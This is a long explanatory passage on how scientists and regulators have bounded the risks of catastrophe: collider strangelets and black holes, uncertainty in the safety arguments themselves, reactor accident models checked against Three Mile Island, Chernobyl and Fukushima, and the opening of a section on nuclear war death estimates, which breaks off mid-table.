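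They spent more effort on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and RHIC would have to be able to make one. The strangelet would then have to survive being slowed down by ordinary matter, attract a nucleus, fuse with it, and keep growing. Kent accepts that the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions are generally regarded as convincing, but adds that the remaining steps would be plausible if those arguments were wrong.

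Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, and these have been striking the bare surface of the Moon for 4.5 billion years. Let M be the number of such collisions comparable to those at RHIC, n the number of collisions RHIC will produce in its planned ten years, and p the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The expected number of dangerous strangelets is Mp on the Moon and np at RHIC. If they form independently, the chance that the Moon survives is e^(−Mp). The Moon is still there, so Mp is unlikely to be much more than 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives a bound on the risk at RHIC:

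risk ≤ n/M

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the collisions are comparable. RHIC fires two beams at each other, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. One made by a cosmic ray would enter the Moon at enormous speed and might break up before it could do any harm. The bound therefore depends on assumptions about how strangelets form and how fast they move, and Jaffe and colleagues gave three versions.

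*Will relativistic heavy ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, 1999) considers cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets produced in those collisions could end up in stars and convert them to strange matter. Astronomers would see the converted stars explode, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often such conversions happen.

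| Evidence | Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Bound on expected deaths (6 billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The supernova figure applies to a rapid destruction of the Earth. For a slow one, which might take up to a billion years, Dar and his co-authors gave a weaker bound of 2×10⁻⁶.

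### Kent's objections

Both groups at first presented these bounds as sufficient on their own. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound for a ten-year run is 2×10⁻⁸, which over 50 million such runs adds up to 1, so it allows for the almost certain destruction of the Earth at some point in that time. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel gave bounds ten times weaker than those in the table and said that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

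In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed at how they had come to write this. On the panel's most cautious assumptions in that first version, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets. Its chance of surviving them would be e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. But the exponent shrinks in proportion to the assumed risk. If the risk at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met about one dangerous strangelet, and its chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent. Survival at those odds would be unsurprising, so the Moon's existence is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. Excluding only the risks that would have given the Moon less than a 5 percent chance of survival makes every lunar bound three times larger.

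Kent's main objection was that nobody had asked how small the bound needed to be. He proposed testing an assurance that the risk is at most p₀ by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew it was exactly p₀. If we wouldn't, the bound by itself is not enough. For a population of 6 billion, a 2×10⁻⁸ risk of killing everyone gives 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that the 2×10⁻⁸ risk is at least as bad if society is averse to risk and counts each additional death at least as heavily as the one before.

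De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population of the world. Kent gave the resulting 120 deaths as an upper bound and stressed that the true risk might well be zero. De Rújula would have been right if Kent had meant the figure as a prediction. As an upper bound, it shows only that the supernova argument is not enough by itself to establish safety.

Comparing the risk with other dangers doesn't show that it is acceptable either. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. The supernova bound, two in a billion a year, would narrowly fail. Kent rejected the test anyway, writing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get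 little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent also tried to derive a limit from existing policy. Britain's radiological protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five, so an equally strict limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then counted future generations. If ten billion people at a time live for 100 years each over the next billion years, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

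This argument is less persuasive than the test. Regulators can demand very low risks from waste sites partly because engineers can achieve them at a bearable cost, and Kent conceded that the benefits of new physics might justify a looser limit. But the test already accounts for those benefits, because it is whether people would accept the stated risk in return for everything they hope to gain from the experiment.

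After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said in its revised version that it had not tried to decide what upper limit was acceptable. It rested the safety case instead on the theoretical arguments, which it considered sufficient by themselves. Kent called this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

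RHIC then ran for more than two decades without incident. This record can't settle the argument, because a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would nearly always have the same one.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The next safety case dealt with the weak point in the lunar argument. Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, physicists knew that it could create microscopic black holes if some theories with extra dimensions of space were right. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that it would not, and asked what would happen if one settled inside the Earth and began to swallow the planet.

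Cosmic rays would also make any black holes that the LHC could make, but the Earth's survival is weak evidence that those from the LHC would be harmless. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at close to the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge it would pass straight through the planet. One made at the LHC could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

Giddings and Mangano therefore considered two cases. In some versions of the theory, a trapped black hole grows so slowly that the Sun will die before the Earth suffers any noticeable effect. In the others, it grows faster, but it would also grow fast inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars. These are dense enough to stop even the black holes that cosmic rays make, so fast-growing black holes should have destroyed them long ago. Yet astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a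 billion years old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that the LHC's black holes posed no significant risk.

This argument is better than the lunar one because it doesn't need the natural collisions to match the artificial ones in speed. It also doesn't rely on black holes evaporating. But it depends on a model of how black holes grow and on what astronomers know about cosmic rays and old stars, and Giddings and Mangano did not give a probability of being wrong about these.

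### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) took up that omission in *Probing the Improbable*, with the LHC as their test case. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they pointed out, the result is the probability given that the argument is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

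P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an experiment at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. Then

P(X) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what the argument implied. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so improving the calculation until it gives 1 in a trillion would barely change the total.

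The lunar bounds show the same effect. The strongest, 2×10⁻¹¹, depends on favourable assumptions about how strangelets form. If there is a one-in-ten chance that those assumptions are wrong, and the most cautious bound, 10⁻⁵, applies when they are, the combined bound is about one in a million, 50,000 times weaker than the strongest one. For the possibility of wrong assumptions to add no more than 2×10⁻¹¹ to the combined bound, the physicists would have to put the chance that the assumptions are wrong at no more than one in 500,000.

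Nobody can measure the chance that an argument is flawed, but Ord and his co-authors used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough minimum. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Kent's own paper, for example, gave twice the correct figure for the panel's most cautious bound until 2015, when he corrected it after a reader queried the number. Like most mistakes, this one didn't change the paper's conclusion.

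The last quantity in the formula, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is easy to forget. A flawed proof of safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous. If somebody had found a mistake in LA-602, there would still have been other reasons to think the air wouldn't ignite. Batzel noted that stars have contained hot nitrogen for billions of years with no sign of unusually fast reactions. Bomb designers also found that even deuterium is hard to ignite on purpose.

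A second argument helps a lot if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example above, that would bring the total risk down to about 1.1 in a billion. But Kent warned that the theoretical and lunar arguments about RHIC are not independent. The lunar bounds use theory to predict how strangelets behave, so both arguments could fail if the theory is wrong.

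In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had allowed for neutrons striking lithium-6 and producing tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium, but they had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. The fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and releasing further neutrons, which split more of the bomb's uranium. Fallout sickened people on inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

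The Castle Bravo designers' model left out a reaction, which made their result wrong by a factor of 2.5 even if their arithmetic was perfect. In LA-602's nitrogen calculation, losses exceeded gains by a factor of 1.6 at the worst temperature, so an error as large as Castle Bravo's would have wiped out the margin there. It would not have done so at the temperatures a bomb can reach, where losses were thousands of times greater than gains. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also gave an unmeasured reaction the highest rate they thought possible, while the Castle Bravo designers in effect gave one a rate of zero.

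Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction releases less than 1 MeV, far too little to help the air burn, so the conclusion about ignition stands. But by the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

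## Reactor accidents: worst-case models against the accident record

Worst-case estimates for reactor accidents can be checked against past cases, unlike calculations about igniting the atmosphere. Analysts have published such estimates since 1957, and several reactors have melted down since then. The highest estimates of immediate deaths were far above the toll of any accident so far. But many people had relied on the opposite claim, that a public catastrophe was impossible, so Chernobyl came as a shock.

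### A worst case without usable odds

In the 1950s, the US Congress was preparing a law on who would pay for a reactor accident, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much such an accident could cost. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, gave the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC published the resulting report in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

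Brookhaven's analysts modeled a 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor, small by later standards. They assumed that it suddenly lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, failed. In their most severe case, half of the core's fission products (the radioactive fragments left when uranium splits) escaped into the air. They calculated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

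The AEC polled experts on the odds of a major accident and reported a figure of about one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody knew the true probability or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the projected deaths and ignored the poll. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping for better news. Reactors had grown and held more fission products, so the new worst case was higher, at perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC tried to soften this figure by estimating the probability of such an accident, but got two estimates that could not be reconciled. Planning Research Corporation, working from the short operating record, found that the probability of a major accident was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. A short record can't give a much lower upper bound.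 After N reactor-years without an accident, an analyst can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/N per reactor-year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million accident-free reactor-years.

The second estimate combined failure data with judgement and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion per reactor-year. If every major accident killed 45,000 people, the first estimate would allow an average of 90 deaths a year from each reactor, while the highest probability in the second would allow an average of one death about every 2,200 years. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency didn't publish the update.

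Activists knew the update existed, and in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue, the AEC's leaders decided they had to release it.

### Why regulators turned to probabilities

Until the mid-1960s the AEC didn't think it needed probabilities to license a reactor. It required the plant to withstand a list of severe accidents and relied on the containment to hold whatever escaped from the core. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that on this view even the worst accident had no consequences for the public. In 1966, reviewers of two large new plants realised that a molten core might break through the containment, so the upper bound on damage could no longer be set at zero. According to Weinberg, the industry now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about.

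In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed a way to make that argument systematic. He disliked the arbitrary choice of which accidents a plant had to withstand, and wanted designers to consider the whole range, including each accident's probability and how much iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid, it would release. He drew a limit line on a graph of probability against size of release. If a possible accident fell above the line, the designer would have to make it less likely or reduce its release.

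If the permitted probability fell tenfold for each tenfold increase in the release, every size of accident at the limit would contribute equally to the average. Farmer made his curve stricter than that for the largest releases because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. A regulator using Farmer's curve can't approve or reject a plant on its worst case alone.

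The method depends on accurate probabilities, and a dispute that began in 1969 showed how inaccurate they could be. In an emergency, control rods shut down the reactor. General Electric calculated that the chance of a routine upset followed by a failure to shut down was less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, and routine upsets occurred about once a year at each plant. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean about one such failure a year nationwide.

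Multiplying the failure rates of separate components can easily give a number as small as General Electric's. If five components each fail once in 1,000 attempts and nothing links their failures, all five will fail together once in a thousand trillion attempts. But at a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown system's relays. Epler allowed for such common causes in the estimate. Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

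In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to estimate both the probabilities and the consequences of reactor accidents. His team's report, WASH-1400, analysed two plants that were about to open, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. For each branch they drew a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. The team used data on those parts to calculate a probability for each of thousands of routes to a melted core.

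Some of the AEC's leaders wanted the study mainly to "bury" WASH-740. The commissioners let Rasmussen go ahead with both halves only in May 1973, after he gave them a rough forecast of a one-in-a-million chance of a core melt with serious health effects, and a worst case of 1,400 early deaths once in 10 billion years. He had done little of the fault-tree work by then. He later calculated the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, far higher than the one in a million that many in the industry assumed. The main causes were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, which the old worst cases had passed over in favour of large pipe breaks.

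WASH-1400 got a hostile reception. Its summary compared the risk from reactors with well-measured risks such as plane crashes, as if both were equally certain. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, partly disowned the study. In March of that year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve let its cooling water escape and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had pointed to this kind of small accident, and Wellock credits Three Mile Island with restoring the study's reputation.

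### How one release gave both 92 deaths and 72,000

In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories finished a study for the NRC on where future reactors should go. To compare 91 sites on equal terms, its analysts assumed the same five releases of radioactive material at each, whatever the plant's design. In the largest, called SST1, the reactor loses every safety system and its containment after an hour and a half, and 45 percent of its iodine and 67 percent of its caesium escape. For this release, the calculated mean number of early deaths (from acute radiation sickness) was 92 at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry.

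The newspapers printed different numbers from those in Sandia's report. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group often critical of nuclear safety, recalls in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* (2011) that the report left out the highest results from its computer runs, but Congressman Ed Markey obtained them and released them with the group. The *Washington Post* ran the story on 1 November 1982. *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*, a transcription by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR), lists peaks of 72,000 early deaths for Peach Bottom and 31,000 for Surry, about 780 and 690 times the means.

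The mean and peak figures assume the same release but differ because of the weather and where people live. Sandia's computer program, CRAC2, sampled the weather at each site, simulated the radioactive cloud under each sample, and counted the people in its path in each of 16 directions. The mean is the average over all these trials, and the peak is the worst one.

Results for one site, Allens Creek in Texas, show how lopsided the distribution is. NRC's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982) contains them, in papers from a briefing that the staff gave after the story broke. Given an SST1 release, there was an 89 percent chance that nobody would die early. The mean was about 31 early deaths, and the peak was about 7,400, with a chance of about one in 41,000. The peak is the number that would have made the headline, but that trial contributes less than 0.2 deaths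 to the mean of 31.

Early deaths vary so much because acute radiation sickness has a threshold. A person has to receive a large dose quickly to die of it, and most weather either thins the cloud too much or carries it over too few people. Deaths peak when the wind blows the cloud towards a town while it is still concentrated, and rain may also have to wash the material down there. For cancer, the models assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, so a cloud that spreads out gives smaller risks to more people. For Peach Bottom, Lyman gives a mean of 2,800 cancer deaths within 500 miles and a peak of 37,000, only about 13 times the mean.

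The NRC's staff answered the press by multiplying out the chain of events that would lead to a peak result at a typical site:

| Event | Chance, given the event before it | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| An SST1 release follows | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one person dies early | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| The worst weather coincides with the worst wind direction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

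The last two steps are fairly reliable because they depend mostly on weather records and population counts. The first two depend on the sort of reasoning that had produced an estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown, and an error in either changes the result by the same factor. The staff thought it "beyond reasonable dispute" that the final probability was very low, but conceded that its exact value was uncertain. That seems right, since even if core melts were ten times as common as they assumed, a peak accident would occur once in 100 million reactor-years.

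The staff could also show that such extreme figures were not new. In a 1980 letter to a Senate committee, the NRC's chairman had given a range of 700 to 50,000 early deaths for accidents with a probability of one in a billion. The letter drew little attention, but similar figures caused alarm two years later when they were published for individual plants without probabilities.

After the briefing, the NRC put Sandia's raw output in its public document room. Bernero (1982), in *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study*, warned that people could easily misinterpret the numbers, and a notice in the file said that nobody should use them to judge the risk at actual plants. CCNR lists the numbers by plant and, for many plants, adds a second range in brackets that is three to four times higher, citing a remark in WASH-1400 about data criteria. For Peach Bottom, that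 gives up to 288,000 early deaths. Sandia never calculated that number, which comes from multiplying a worst case by a further pessimistic factor, the kind of compounding that chemical regulators had argued about.

### The 2012 study and the threefold dispute

The NRC came to think that some of its studies were too pessimistic to describe a real accident, and it analyzed the same two plants again. The draft of the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* came out in January 2012. One computer model simulated the melting core hour by hour, and a second simulated the radioactive cloud, the evacuation and the radiation doses. Most of the scenarios were blackouts in which an earthquake cuts off the plant's mains and backup electricity. The analysts ran each scenario once with the operators' emergency measures succeeding and once without them.

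Even without those measures, the accidents unfolded much more slowly than SST1. At Peach Bottom, radioactive material began to escape after 8 hours in the fastest blackout and after 20 hours in the most likely one. By then, nearly everyone within ten miles had left or was about to leave. The accidents also released less material, including at most 2 percent of the caesium. Iodine releases were mostly between 0.5 and 2 percent, but reached 16 percent in one accident at Surry, where a pipe broke outside the containment. The risk of early death was essentially zero at both plants.

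That result applies only to the accidents the analysts chose. They generally left out any with a probability below one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10 million if the containment failed early or the release bypassed it. In the draft's abstract, they described their results as the realistic outcomes of severe reactor accidents. Chang, Schaperow and colleagues (2012) narrowed this to "select" severe accidents in the final version, published that November. A study of this kind can show that the likelier meltdowns would cause few or no early deaths, but not that 72,000 is impossible.

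The change in cancer risk was much smaller. To measure it, the analysts put the 1982 release into their new model and left everything else alone, including the evacuation. They then compared the average risk of a fatal cancer, given that the accident happens, with the risk from their own largest releases:

| Plant and distance | With the 1982 release | With the largest new release | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
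| Peach Bottom, within 10 miles | 3,300 in a million | 210 in a million | 16 |
| Peach Bottom, within 50 miles | 460 in a million | 190 in a million | 2.4 |
| Surry, within 10 miles | 10,000 in a million | 300 in a million | 33 |
| Surry, within 50 miles | 1,500 in a million | 160 in a million | 9 |

Lyman had seen an earlier draft, from October 2010, which covered Peach Bottom and differed from the 1982 results by a factor of about three within 50 miles. He argued that a factor of three was meaningless given the large uncertainties in the field, so the NRC had in effect confirmed the 1982 results after spending five years trying to show that they were too high. With 5.5 million people living within 50 miles, the draft's risk of 160 in a million came to 880 cancer deaths. He added that this was an average over weather conditions, and because the peak in the 1982 results had been 13 times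 the mean, he thought the toll in bad weather might be as high as 10,000.

Lyman is right that the threefold difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The NRC's analysts also tried ignoring all doses below the level that Americans receive from natural and medical sources, because scientists disagree about whether such doses cause cancer. For the most likely blackout at Peach Bottom, this cut the estimated cancer risk within ten miles about 150-fold. Lyman also had good reason to doubt the assumption that a fifth of the people living 10 to 20 miles away would leave promptly without being ordered to.

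But "confirmed" is too strong. The comparison tested the old release in a new model rather than repeating the 1982 calculation. It also does not support the peak of 72,000 early deaths, the figure that had alarmed the public. At Surry, which was not in the draft that Lyman saw, the risk within 50 miles fell ninefold.

Releasing over 30 times less caesium reduces cancer deaths only a little, probably because the authorities decide how much radiation people receive afterwards. In the most likely blackout at Peach Bottom, 99 percent of the cancer risk to people within ten miles came from returning to slightly contaminated land once the dose fell below the state's limit. After a larger release, the same limit would keep people out of a larger area for longer. Much of the extra harm would then be lost homes and farms, which the NRC's analysts did not report.

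### Nature as the last barrier

Three Mile Island had raised the opposite question of why so little had escaped. Levenson and Rahn argued in 1980 that chemistry and gravity always work, even when engineers have built a barrier badly or operators have switched it off. Iodine combines with caesium in the fuel to form caesium iodide, which dissolves in water. Steam condenses on the fine particles that carry much of the radioactivity, and the particles clump together and fall. Material that remains airborne sticks to walls, pipes and paint, or lodges in the cracks through which it might have leaked.

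They had a good deal of experimental evidence. In tests at Hanford in Washington state, molten fuel released between a half and a tenth as much radioactivity in steam as in air. With steam present, 60 percent of the released iodine settled inside the apparatus, compared with 10 percent in dry air. In Idaho, engineers had deliberately destroyed small reactors in the open. One of them, SPERT-I, released about 1 percent of its fission products to the air, compared with a forecast of 16 percent.

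The accident at SL-1 was closer to the real thing. This small military reactor in Idaho exploded on 3 January 1961 when somebody pulled out a control rod too far during maintenance, killing all three men present. It had no containment, only a draughty sheet-metal building. Even so, very little escaped:

| Substance | In the core (curies) | Escaped (curies) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 28,000 | 20 | 0.07% |
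| Caesium-137 | 3,100 | 0.5 | 0.016% |
| Strontium-90 | 3,070 | 0.1 | 0.003% |

The fuel that melted held about a fifth of the fission products, and only about 0.4 percent of the iodine in that fuel escaped. At Three Mile Island, which was a thousand times as powerful, 15 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Levenson and Rahn put this at less than one part in ten million of the iodine in the core. About 2.5 million curies of xenon and krypton also escaped, but these gases hardly react with anything and soon disperse.

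They concluded that official estimates of exposure might be too high by a factor of ten or more. They also made a much stronger claim, that natural processes would keep any significant radioactivity close to the plant no matter how the engineering failed, so a public catastrophe "will not occur".

The evidence for the bold conclusion had gaps that a reader could have seen at the time. At Three Mile Island the containment held, so the accident could not show how far natural processes alone would have limited the release. SL-1 had a thermal power of 3 megawatts, and after the explosion its core gave off far too little heat to keep driving material out for days. Levenson and Rahn also cited the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, where a reactor with no containment burned for more than two days, but filters at the top of its chimney caught much of the radioactive dust.

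The most telling gap was between two tests in Idaho. When engineers blew up a reactor called SNAPTRAN-3 in a tank of water, all the iodine stayed in the water. In another test, with a dry tank, a large amount of iodine escaped. Levenson and Rahn gave the dry-tank result a single sentence because they expected that a melting power reactor would always have plenty of steam and water around it.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

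On 26 April 1986, a power surge blew apart a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had no Western-style containment, and the explosion tore off the building's roof. The graphite in the exposed core burned, and the core released radioactive material for about ten days. The heat carried much of this material more than a kilometre up, away from the water and surfaces that might have trapped it. The accident provided the means of dispersal that Levenson and Rahn said did not exist.

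The table compares the releases from real accidents with the assumed and modelled ones. The Chernobyl figures come from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and the Fukushima figures come from UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation.

| Accident | Share of iodine-131 released | Share of caesium-137 released |
|---|---|---|
| SST1 (assumed in 1982) | 45% | 67% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 50–60% | 20–40% |
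| Fastest Peach Bottom blackout (modelled by the NRC) | 12% | 2% |
| Fukushima, 2011 (three reactors) | 2–8% | 1–3% |
| SL-1, 1961 | 0.07% | 0.016% |

Chernobyl released a larger share of its iodine than Sandia's worst case assumed, and its reactor was more than six times as powerful as the one in WASH-740. Yet about 30 people died in the first few months, all plant staff or emergency workers, compared with 3,400 early deaths in WASH-740 and tens of thousands in Sandia's peak results. Nobody in Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people about three kilometres away, died of acute radiation sickness, although the authorities waited a day and a half to evacuate it. The cloud rose high, and its most concentrated part missed the town. That was lucky but not unusual, since the NRC estimated that nine in ten SST1 releases would cause no early deaths among the public.

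The toll from cancer is larger and much less certain. By 2015, some 19,000 thyroid cancers had been found in people exposed as children or teenagers. UNSCEAR attributes roughly a quarter of these, about 5,000 cases, to the accident, and nearly all of those were treatable. For cancers of all kinds, NRC cites a 2006 World Health Organization estimate that Chernobyl would cause 16,000 deaths across Europe. Nobody can confirm this by counting, because Europeans will develop several hundred million cancers from other causes by 2065. The estimate also assumes that even tiny doses carry some risk. If the estimate is about right, Chernobyl's toll falls between the mean of 2,800 cancer deaths and the peak of 37,000 in the 1982 results for Peach Bottom, although those covered a smaller area.

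Levenson and Rahn had ruled out any accident that caused widespread and serious harm to public health, and the thousands of children with thyroid cancer after Chernobyl were such harm. Their claim can't be defended as applying only to American reactors, with water throughout and a strong containment, because they claimed support from every reactor accident in history. Those accidents included Windscale, where graphite also burned without a containment, so they could not exclude Chernobyl for the same features.

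The Fukushima accident tested Levenson and Rahn's narrower claim. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant, whose reactors resembled those at Peach Bottom, and three cores melted. Water and steam were plentiful, and each reactor had a containment, though these leaked or failed. The share of caesium that escaped was at most a twentieth of that in SST1, so the claim held for caesium, and the NRC's blackout model came close to the real figure. But the share of iodine that escaped was at least 200,000 times greater than at Three Mile Island, and contamination spread far enough that the government had to evacuate Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres away. In all, roughly 150,000 people left their homes.

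Fukushima also showed that two assumptions in the NRC's study were too mild. Its analysts had considered one reactor at a time and stopped counting releases after 48 hours. At Fukushima, three reactors melted within days of each other, and significant releases went on for weeks. The wind blew most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, and the same accident would have contaminated far more land if the wind had blown inland.

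No one at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness. For compensation purposes, the Japanese government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as related to his radiation exposure, and UNSCEAR expects no detectable rise in cancer among residents. The evacuation did more visible harm. Officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of the disaster and its aftermath, many of them old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. Some of those who died had fled tsunami damage rather than the reactors, and staying would have meant higher radiation doses. Still, Levenson and Rahn's advice to weigh the dangers of moving people as carefully as the dangers of radiation seems to have held up better at Fukushima than their forecast.

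The accident record can now also be used to check estimates of how likely a meltdown is. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and cores have melted in three well-known accidents, affecting five reactors. If the chance of a melt were one in a million per reactor-year, as many in the industry once believed, the odds against three such accidents would be several hundred thousand to one. At the NRC's 1982 figure of one in 10,000, the expected number of accidents would be about two, and the chance of three or more would be about one in three.

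## Nuclear war: what an arsenal could kill and what a war would do

No event has tested the worst-case estimates for nuclear war as Chernobyl tested those for reactors. The only nuclear attacks so far are the two the United States made on Japan in August 1945. Analysts can still split an estimate into steps and check each one against weapons tests, city fires and wildfires. This works well for blast, which the nuclear powers measured in many tests, but badly for burning cities and for how governments and farmers would respond. Most of the deaths in the largest estimates depend on those last two steps.

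### Counting Hiroshimas

The Hiroshima bomb had the energy of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tonnes) of TNT. It killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, or about 9,300 per kiloton. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) puts the world's stockpile in 2023 at about 12,500 warheads. Suppose these average 200 kilotons, a round figure for illustration. At Hiroshima's rate of deaths per kiloton, they would kill about 23 billion people, nearly three times the number alive.

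In the mid-1980s SCOPE, an international committee of environmental scientists, wrote that the NATO and Warsaw Pact arsenals held the explosive power of about one million Hiroshima bombs. The comparison is roughly right for energy, but it can't be used to estimate deaths, because multiplying Hiroshima's toll of about 140,000 by one million gives 140 billion, when the world had fewer than five billion people.

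Hiroshima's death rate per kiloton did not hold in Nagasaki three days later, where a more powerful bomb, at about 21 kilotons, killed roughly half as many people. According to the National Academies, the fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima, possibly because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.

Larger bombs also kill fewer people per kiloton by blast. Blast energy fills a volume, as Postol explained in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986), so the distance at which it can flatten a house grows only as the cube root of the yield, and the area it flattens grows as the yield to the power of two-thirds. A 200-kiloton bomb is 13 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb but flattens only 5.6 times the area.

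An attacker also runs out of crowded places to hit. In a study of famine after nuclear war, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) listed the direct deaths from several attacks on cities. In one, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons kill 127 million people in India and Pakistan, about 500,000 per warhead. In another, 4,400 warheads of the same size kill 360 million in the United States, Russia, China and allied countries, about 82,000 per warhead. Differences in population density explain part of the gap. But anyone who fires thousands of warheads at cities must also send many of them to small towns or to places already destroyed.

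Military planners have priorities other than killing as many people as possible. The National Academies assume that most warheads would go to missile silos, bases and command posts, because each side would want to stop the other from firing back. Many warheads would never explode, because some are in reserve or under maintenance and others would fail, be intercepted or be destroyed on the ground. The fighting might also stop before either side had used everything. Studies since 1975 have therefore assumed that half of the available weapons are used. That fraction is a judgement, and the 1985 study that explained it said only that it should be right to within a factor of two, which allows for anything from a quarter of the weapons to all of them.

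In the Academies' largest scenario, 2,000 warheads explode, 400 of them in or near cities. The table applies these corrections one at a time. The last two rows use the scenario's yields, which average about 400 kilotons.

| What the calculation counts | Deaths |
|---|---|
| All 12,500 warheads, at Hiroshima's deaths per kiloton | 23 billion |
| All 12,500 warheads, at Hiroshima's deaths per square kilometre destroyed | 9.8 billion |
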